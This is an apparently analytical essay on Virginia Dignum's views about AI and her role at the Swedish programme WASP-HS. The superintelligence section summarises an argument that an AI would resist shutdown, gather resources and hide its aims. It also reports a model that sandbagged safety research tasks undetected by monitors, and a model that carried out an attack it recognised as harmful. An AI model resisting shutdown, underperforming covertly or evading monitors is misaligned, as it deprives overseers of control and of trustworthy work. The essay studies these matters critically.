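Dignum's own views are easier to establish than her share in joint texts. She told the 2025 forum that AI is not weather, and developed the comparison in a July 2026 interview with the Carnegie Council, an American ethics organisation. People can check the forecast and take an umbrella, but they cannot change the weather. Dignum thinks many policymakers treat AI the same way and deal only with its consequences, even though people build AI and can build it differently or not at all.

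She also argues that the belief that AI is inevitable benefits the heads of the large technology companies, who need enormous investments and would rather not have the public question them. Money that a pension fund or a government puts into AI is unavailable for anything else. In the interview she calls the investments a pyramid scheme, which pays old investors with new investors' money and has few or no customers. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's revenue, which rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). The company still made an operating loss, however, and investors may yet lose a great deal.

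The main claim is better supported. American voters voted against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on them in November 2026 (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*). OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models for eleven days that autumn after one of them had gained limited internet access (*Managing frontier AI risk*, November 2026). Stopping permanently is harder, because a company that stops alone expects its competitors to continue. Dignum proposes acting through international organisations, although she concedes that they are not keeping up with the race.

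People who fear superintelligence often share her objection to fatalism. In *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence*, Häggström objects to a Swedish editor's conclusion that the die was cast and people could only await the outcome.

Dignum's other concern in the interview was who gets to take part. She welcomed Pope Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical on AI but criticised the Vatican for involving Anthropic while leaving little room for civil society or the low-paid workers who prepare training data. Seven years earlier, critics of the HLEG had made much the same complaint about industry's role in it.

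### Does regulation help innovation?

In *The AI paradox*, Dignum (2026) presents her views to general readers through eight paradoxes, one of which concerns regulation. She argues that rules let companies innovate, much as brakes let people drive faster, because the public will not adopt a technology it distrusts. Eltjo Poort of the IT consultancy CGI made a more practical argument at the 2025 forum, that knowing what the law requires lets a company get on with its work instead of hesitating while it guesses.

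Both arguments depend on the quality of the rules. In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). The Commission had proposed the delay partly because the technical standards that companies needed for compliance were not ready. This supports Poort, but it also means that Europe's main AI law for a time created the uncertainty that regulation is supposed to remove. Dignum's argument needs evidence about particular rules, which an analogy with brakes cannot provide.

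The argument that regulation speeds up the adoption of AI also fits poorly with Dignum's other views. In the Carnegie interview she asks why people want to do everything faster and suggests that slower development might be better. If so, faster adoption is a weak reason to regulate. Tarnoff (2026), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence Anyway?*, a review for The Nation, criticises the argument from the left. He sees a very European faith that government, industry and civil society can harmonise their interests, and doubts that technology companies will submit without a fight. He would restrict AI to certain areas of life instead of helping it to spread safely.

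### The limits of AI, tested against 2026

The book's first paradox is that the more AI can do, the more it shows what is irreplaceable in human intelligence. Kirkus Reviews called the book a "nuanced, hopeful vision" but wanted more about government funding of AI. Tarnoff found the paradoxes a good way to organise the subject but thought the claims about AI's limits would have been easier to defend ten years earlier.

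He quotes Dignum's list of things AI struggles with, including creativity, empathy, moral discernment, complex reasoning and reasoning about how concepts relate to each other. She also holds that language models do not think or know anything and merely simulate patterns in their training data.

The book came out in February 2026, and the part about reasoning was wrong by the end of the year, if not before. AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. The model got 49 right, and in several cases the human solution turned out to be wrong. Because the answers were unpublished, the model could not have copied them from its training data. If it was only simulating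 patterns, then that is enough for complex reasoning.

The evidence on creativity and judgment is less clear. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. The British security test supports Dignum's view on moral discernment, because the model could describe an attack as harmful and still carried it out.

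In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and other Fields Medal winners accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but called solutions a proxy for the real goal of understanding. They were worried about mathematics and did not try to show that a machine understands nothing. Still, they drew a distinction Dignum needs between solving a problem and understanding it, since a proof can be correct even when nobody has learned much from it.

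Tarnoff also quotes her as saying that the core difference lies in "the essence of being": humans feel and AI calculates. No theorem could refute this claim, but it is much less reassuring in this form, because an employer who replaces an accountant with software does not need the software to feel anything. Dignum says in the Carnegie interview that people stop calling something AI once it works, as happened with chess programs and spam filters. Lists of uniquely human abilities tend to shrink in the same way, so it would be safer not to base human dignity on such a list.

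### Superintelligence and the loss of control

Dignum says that expecting AI to surpass human intelligence is like expecting aeroplanes to lay eggs because they keep getting better at flying. She also argues that intelligence is collective, so two people working together are already a superintelligence if the word means something more intelligent than any one person. She thinks society should use AI to help people cooperate instead of building what she calls an artificial god.

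The comparison with aeroplanes fails because an aeroplane can fly faster than any bird without laying eggs. The point about cooperation is good, but it also applies to machines. About 10,000 agents worked together on the Navier–Stokes problem. If intelligence grows through cooperation, that is a reason to expect more from such groups.

She also thinks the fear of superintelligence is misdirected. According to Kirkus, she replies to Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer who warns of catastrophe, that AI systems lack humanlike motives and that people should worry more about those who develop, own and deploy them. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), of the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, hold a related but milder view. They take long-term risks seriously but object to superintelligence getting outsized attention while existing models already urgently need governance.

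*On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) cites two early studies on whether concern about extinction draws attention away from AI's present harms. One found that AI ethics gained attention and resources in 2023, after open letters about extinction had received wide news coverage. In the other, an experiment, people who had first read about such risks showed more support for dealing with present harms. As Häggström says, neither study is conclusive, but both suggest that concern about extinction does not reduce attention to present harms.

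Häggström's argument that AI may escape control does not require humanlike motives. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence through a crude search, and it would be strange if nothing better were possible. Engineers should therefore be able to build machines that far surpass people at whatever it takes to gain power, perhaps soon.
2. Intelligence does not determine goals. A very capable system could pursue almost anything, including something that its makers specified badly.
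3. Some steps help with nearly every goal. A system that someone switches off cannot finish its task, so it has a reason to resist. It also has reasons to acquire resources, and to hide its aims until it is strong enough.

Häggström admits that this is not a proof. The third step is the weakest, because it assumes a system that pursues one goal consistently over a long time, and today's models often do not. Reckless behaviour in the 2026 security tests is some evidence that a model can do harm while pursuing a task, without any drive for power. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) is closer to the worry about hidden aims. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as capabilities research. It did not disclose that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors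 mostly missed the underperformance. This is far from a machine taking over the world, but it shows that the absence of humanlike drives does not guarantee control. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely.

Häggström debated Dignum in October 2023 and cites the debate as a typical case of counterarguments that fail when examined. He was her opponent, so his verdict should not count for much. But the reply that Kirkus reports does not address his second and third steps, and the results of 2026 make the first step look more plausible than it did then.

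Despite their quarrel, Häggström and Dignum are fairly close in their practical demands. Häggström wants people who work on present harms and people who fear an AI takeover to unite against companies that race ahead with AI development, and Dignum wants those companies to be accountable for what they build. Question zero, whether a system should exist at all, applies to superintelligence as much as to a program that sorts benefit claims.

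## How far Dignum's outlook shaped WASP-HS

As its first director, Dignum had more formal power in WASP-HS than on any of the expert bodies, but she neither chose the programme's subject nor controlled its money. Her influence is easiest to see in the programme's descriptions of itself and in a joint paper on research methods, and there is little sign of it in the choice of projects.

### Founding and budget

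The idea of such a programme is older than Dignum's move to Sweden. According to the Marcus and Amalia Wallenberg Foundation's *WASP–HS*, an undated account from after the release of ChatGPT, people were already discussing the human and social side of AI when the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation decided to launch WASP. The funders are describing their own history and may overstate their foresight, but WASP did begin about three years before Dignum arrived.

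The Marianne and Marcus Wallenberg Foundation, which mostly funds social science, and the Marcus and Amalia Wallenberg Foundation, which mostly funds the humanities, publicly launched WASP-HS on 4 June 2019 and promised it up to SEK 660 million over ten years. The latter's press release, *Wallenberg Foundations Launch Initiative for Humanistic and Social Scientific Research in AI* (2019), lists the main subjects as the ethical, economic, labour-market, social and legal aspects of AI. It also calls Dignum one of the main reasons for basing the programme in Umeå. This is the firmest evidence that she influenced WASP-HS, since it comes from the people who made the decision, but it concerns only the programme's location and doesn't show that she shaped what it would study.

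The table compares the launch targets with two later sets of figures. The middle column comes from *WASP-HS highlighting person-centered healthcare and AI*, a news item from Umeå University (Hansson, 2021).

| | Launch, June 2019 | March 2021 | Foundation's later account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral students | Up to 70 | Up to 70 | About 100 |
| New research groups | At least 10 | At least 11 | No figure |
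| Visiting professors | 12 | 12 | No figure |
| Research projects | No figure | Almost 30 | No figure |
| Researchers and doctoral students together | No figure | No figure | About 250 |
| Money | Up to SEK 660 million over ten years | Up to SEK 660 million over ten years | SEK 765 million, 2019–2031 |

The programme has passed its target for doctoral students, although the later count may include some it does not fund. In *Affiliated PhD students with WASP-HS*, a message to a mailing list for researchers, Lee (2025) says that the graduate school also admits affiliated students, who take its courses and can apply for money to study abroad.

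The programme's budget has grown more slowly than its length. Early documents had it ending in 2028, and the Swedish Collegium for Advanced Study's *SCAS Welcomed Visitors from the Wallenberg AI, Autonomous Systems and Software Program* (2024) gave 2029. The budget has risen from SEK 660 million over ten years, or 66 million a year, to SEK 765 million over thirteen years, or about 59 million a year. These figures don't measure quality, and the foundation's account gives no count of finished doctorates or publications and cites no outside evaluation.

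### Who decided what

The foundations set the budget and broad themes, chose the host and awarded the grants. Umeå University took overall responsibility for running the programme. Kerstin Sahlin, a professor of public management at Uppsala, became chair and was still chair at the time of the foundation's later account. She had held a senior position for the humanities and social sciences at the Swedish Research Council from 2013 to 2018, so she knew far more than Dignum about how Sweden funds these fields.

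In its version of the launch release, Umeå University (2019) called Sahlin the scientific director. The foundation, in its own version, called Sahlin the chair and Dignum the scientific director. The foundation's version is probably right, because Dignum used that title herself.

Dignum also chaired the management team, which ran and developed the programme. Lund University's *Management Team WASP-HS, appointed member 2019-2024* lists five other members: cognitive scientist Christian Balkenius, philosopher Ingar Brinck, legal scholar Anna-Sara Lind, Umeå computer scientist Helena Lindgren, and Francis Lee, who studies science and technology as social activities. Dignum could not simply have imposed a computer scientist's view of ethics on this group.

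Every member of the team except Dignum and Brinck also led a project in the first round of grants. It is not clear whether they joined the team before or after they won the money. Their grants meant that the team was not neutral about the programme's direction, though a national programme in a small country will struggle to find managers who have no stake in its grants.

Dignum was still director on 22 March 2021, when Hansson quoted her in that role. Christofer Edling, a sociologist at Lund University, had replaced her by 25 March 2025, the date on Umeå University's *Wallenberg AI, Autonomous Systems and Software Program*. Without a more exact handover date, it is hard to credit either director with decisions made in between, such as the change of name from "Humanities" to "Humanity".

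### The wording of the programme

In *AI is multidisciplinary*, Dignum (2019) introduced the programme to computer scientists. She wrote that WASP-HS would study the effects of AI and how its findings could contribute to "trustworthy and responsible systems".

The second aim, designing responsible systems, looks like Dignum's own addition. In the launch release, the foundations wrote about studying the consequences of AI. Only Dignum, in a quotation, mentioned methods and tools for designing systems that do not clash with human values. An early description by WASP lists the themes and the graduate school but leaves out this aim.

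In 2026 WASP and WASP-HS published their first joint call for projects on WASP's website. Its description of WASP-HS follows the 2019 article almost word for word. In both texts, researchers tackle the "challenges and impact" (or "impacts") of coming technology shifts and contribute to the theory and practice of the human side of AI. Both texts also add "cultural" to the list of aspects in the launch release.

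The surviving sentences show a real influence, but it may not be Dignum's. She could have copied them from a programme document that Sahlin or the management team wrote. The 2026 description omits the phrase most typical of her, about trustworthy and responsible systems, and the wording that remains is so general that almost any director could have written it.

### The projects

The first call for projects went out in spring 2019, according to Linköping University's *WASP Humanities and Society at IEI and TEMA*, so it came before the public launch and only months after Dignum moved to Sweden. In September the Marianne and Marcus Wallenberg Foundation awarded SEK 96 million to 16 projects, or SEK 6 million each over five years. WASP-HS's announcement, *16 projekt inom AI och autonoma system får anslag* (2019), does not name the reviewers. Dignum led none of the projects. Uppsala got four,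 Lund three and Umeå one, which was Helena Lindgren's study of digital companions for people with stress-related illness.

Some of the 16 asked questions that Dignum also asks:

- Stefan Larsson at Lund studied how transparent AI has to be for consumers, companies and regulators.
- Balkenius's group asked which values and norms people should use to judge autonomous systems, and what mechanisms a system would need in order to follow a given ethical theory.
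- Morten Fjeld at Chalmers studied "social drones", meaning drones that assist people in everyday life. One of the project's questions was whether the technology is useful at all or its risks outweigh its benefits, which is very close to question zero.

Other projects had little to do with responsible AI in Dignum's sense. Oskar Nordström Skans, an economist at Uppsala, studied what happens to jobs, skills and families when firms adopt AI. Valentin Jeutner at Lund examined the legal significance of quantum computers. Asad Sayeed's group in Gothenburg worked on political "dog whistles", phrases that sound neutral to most people but carry a special meaning for some. Lind, a member of Dignum's management team, led a project on whether a strong AI with a will of its own is possible and what it would do to democracy and human dignity. The programme funded this work even though Dignum considers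 fear of superintelligence, a related subject, misdirected.

A director with a firm agenda and the freedom to choose would probably not have chosen this collection. The overlaps with Dignum's outlook also have a simpler explanation. By 2019 many people were writing about transparency and ethics in AI, and Dignum's own article mentions at least 84 public–private initiatives that had issued principles. Researchers who answered a call on the ethical and social aspects of AI would have proposed such topics whoever ran the programme.

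A later project at Linköping, *Operationalising ethics for AI*, comes closest to Dignum's own method. It looks at three gaps between ethical concern and practice. Technologists often fail to notice that something is an ethical issue. When they do notice, they have many tools but few clear routes to action. Companies and their clients also lack a clear framework for deciding who is responsible for the result. Design for Values tries to solve the same problem, though the complaint about tools could also apply to the Umeå group's Glass Box.

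WASP-HS has supported more work at Umeå since the first round. The university lists eight projects, on subjects including art and AI, causality in large datasets, and artificial agents in online political debate. One of them, on AI, democracy and self-determination, also appears among the projects of Dignum's research group, so the programme did fund work close to her. But other funders paid for the Glass Box and HumanE AI Net, and Dignum's role as director of WASP-HS at the time does not by itself make either a product of the programme.

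### Reference meetings and teaching

WASP-HS also held "community reference meetings", where researchers met public bodies and companies to discuss problems in a particular sector. The meeting on healthcare took place online on 25 March 2021. Maja Fjaestad, state secretary to Sweden's health minister, gave the keynote, and four roundtables followed. They covered combining different kinds of patient data, the hidden work behind data in biomedical AI, the citizen's view of AI for preventing illness, and robots in healthcare. The participants planned to publish their conclusions.

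Hansson quotes Dignum as saying that realistic uses of AI in medicine are "human-centred in nature" and therefore need several disciplines. The roundtable format suits Dignum's argument that an AI system includes the people and organisations around it. But the grant holders seem to have supplied the content, since all four roundtable chairs had taken part in the first 16 projects and the topics were close to their own research. Hansson lists universities, care providers and technology companies as participants but not patients, although Dignum wants the people affected to have a say. Any Wallenberg programme would also be expected to hold meetings with industry, since WASP had long worked with companies.

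Teaching is a more promising place to look for her influence. In a 2019 article, Dignum complained that most AI courses turn out engineers with too narrow a view of their task. She wanted engineers to learn about governance and human rights, and law students to learn how AI works. Nordin (2022) reports in *WASP-ED to Make Swedish Universities at the Forefront of AI Education* that, two years after Dignum's article, the Marianne and Marcus Wallenberg Foundation gave SEK 18.6 million to WASP-HS and WASP to develop WASP-ED, a national programme for AI education. Both programmes might have wanted this without Dignum, and she may no longer have been director by then. But she had already called for something similar in print, which is not true of most of the other resemblances between her outlook and WASP-HS.

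### Joint papers on research across disciplines

In February 2023 Dignum and 19 co-authors proposed rules for judging research that does not fit into one field. *On the importance of AI research beyond disciplines* (Dignum, Casey et al., 2023) names her as the initiator. Her co-authors came from departments of law, philosophy, psychology, management and computing, among others. Five had worked on the first 16 WASP-HS projects, and she may well have known them through the programme. The paper does not mention WASP-HS, but it shows Dignum persuading people from a wide range of fields to sign a common position.

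Dignum and colleagues complain that universities judge research by the methods of a single discipline and promote people on the same basis. A project across disciplines has to work out its own method first, which takes time and earns little credit. They therefore want reviewers to ask every applicant in AI research to "justify why only one discipline was applied". They also want quality to be measured partly by whether research engages the people concerned and contributes to change, and they want researchers to no longer be pressed to name their discipline.

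The first proposal would at least make applicants think. The second could do damage, because a careful study that finds AI has had no effect would contribute little to change. Nordström Skans's questions about jobs mostly require good economics, and requiring the economists to add a philosopher might not improve the project.

A longer version, *On the Importance of AI Research Beyond Disciplines*, followed a year later with only seven authors, including both Dignums but none of the five from the first projects. Dignum, Casey and colleagues (2024) criticise the "ethical, legal and social issues" model, which grew out of the Human Genome Project and in which scientists and engineers develop the technology while lawyers, ethicists and social scientists deal with its consequences. They prefer what they call "agonistic-antagonistic" research, in which disciplines challenge each other's basic assumptions.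 They give the example of a city that uses AI to improve its traffic lights but never considers having fewer cars.

The 2024 paper warns against "new exclusionary silos around the study of AI and society". It does not name WASP-HS, but a reader could fairly apply the warning to it, because the foundations had set up one programme to develop AI and a separate one to study its ethical, economic, social and legal aspects. If Dignum shared that view while she was director, she was evidently unable to change this basic structure.

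The colleagues may also have changed Dignum's outlook. In 2019 she wrote that the humanities and social sciences were needed to "better build, understand and use AI", which gives them a supporting role in a technical project. The 2024 paper objects to treating other fields only as sources of inspiration for technology, and it takes most of its theory from social scientists who study science. Her 2022 work on relational AI was already moving in this direction, so the joint papers cannot be the only cause of the change.

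The 2026 joint call is a practical test of the papers' principles. It required researchers from both programmes in every project, and suggested placing social scientists in technical groups or technical researchers in WASP-HS groups. These provisions meet part of the criticism. But the call offered only SEK 8 million, at most 2 million of it from WASP-HS, for projects of one or two years, while according to the 2024 paper the real results of such work often appear only after five to ten years. The main criteria were scientific quality, feasibility, the merits of the applicants and their environment, and future impact on the two programmes. "Interdisciplinary potential" was on a second list of factors the assessors would also consider. Each lead applicant had to submit a CV and up to ten publications. The rules for judging research had changed little in the direction Dignum and colleagues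 wanted, even though the foundations had earmarked the money for cooperation.

Dignum also wrote a 2023 handbook chapter with Simon Lindgren, a sociologist at Umeå. The chapter also crosses disciplines, but a collaboration between two professors at one university is weaker evidence about a national programme than a paper with 20 authors.

### WASP-HS under Christofer Edling

Much stayed the same after the handover. Sahlin remained chair and Umeå still coordinated the programme. Helena Lindgren, who had served on Dignum's management team and signed the 2023 paper, became co-director. Umeå University also lists her in a research management group of WASP. Edling's background is quite different from Dignum's. Lund University describes Edling's research as based mainly on surveys and statistics and focused above all on social networks.

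The foundation's later account divides the research into five themes:

- responsibility, ethics, regulation, and the implementation and use of AI
- democracy, political behaviour and international governance
- communication, media and the interaction of people and machines
- finance, work, organisation and management
- knowledge, classification and learning

"Responsibility" comes first among the five themes and was not in the launch release's list, so Dignum may have influenced its inclusion. But the word is common in AI ethics, and Sahlin says these issues were among the core aims from the start. The 2019 projects would fit easily under the five themes, which therefore look more like a way of sorting what the programme already funded than a new direction.

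Edling says in the same account that the new technologies "are very much what we make of them", which is close to Dignum's remark that AI is not weather. But sociologists have argued for decades that people shape technology, so Edling need not have taken the view from her. Edling asks what AI does to society and to how people see themselves, and whether workers should treat it as a colleague or an appliance. The account does not discuss methods for building responsible systems, the part of the programme's purpose that Dignum stressed in 2019.

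The international work has become more ambitious. In 2026 WASP-HS and the Swedish Collegium for Advanced Study, a research institute in Uppsala, started a series of workshops with partners in Tokyo and Stellenbosch. According to the Collegium's *Human Futures*, the series is based on the premise that AI is not a single, universal technology, because different societies shape it and it changes them in different ways. The first workshop, in May 2026, dealt with how AI affects knowledge and universities. Two more are due in South Africa and Japan in 2027. Dignum called for attention to cultural diversity in her 2019 article and later drew on African philosophy, so the initiative would suit her. But international partnerships were part of the plan from the start, and social scientists routinely compare societies.

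On 19 November 2026 the Wallenberg foundations announced a much larger commitment of SEK 2.4 billion through 2039 to a general programme in the humanities and social sciences, with 275 doctoral students and 100 postdoctoral researchers. The Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation's *The Wallenberg Foundations award SEK 2.5 billion to a research program* gives the rise of AI as a reason and says the fields have been underfunded for years. Dignum is a senior adviser to the foundations and may have encouraged them, but the announcement mentions neither her nor WASP-HS.
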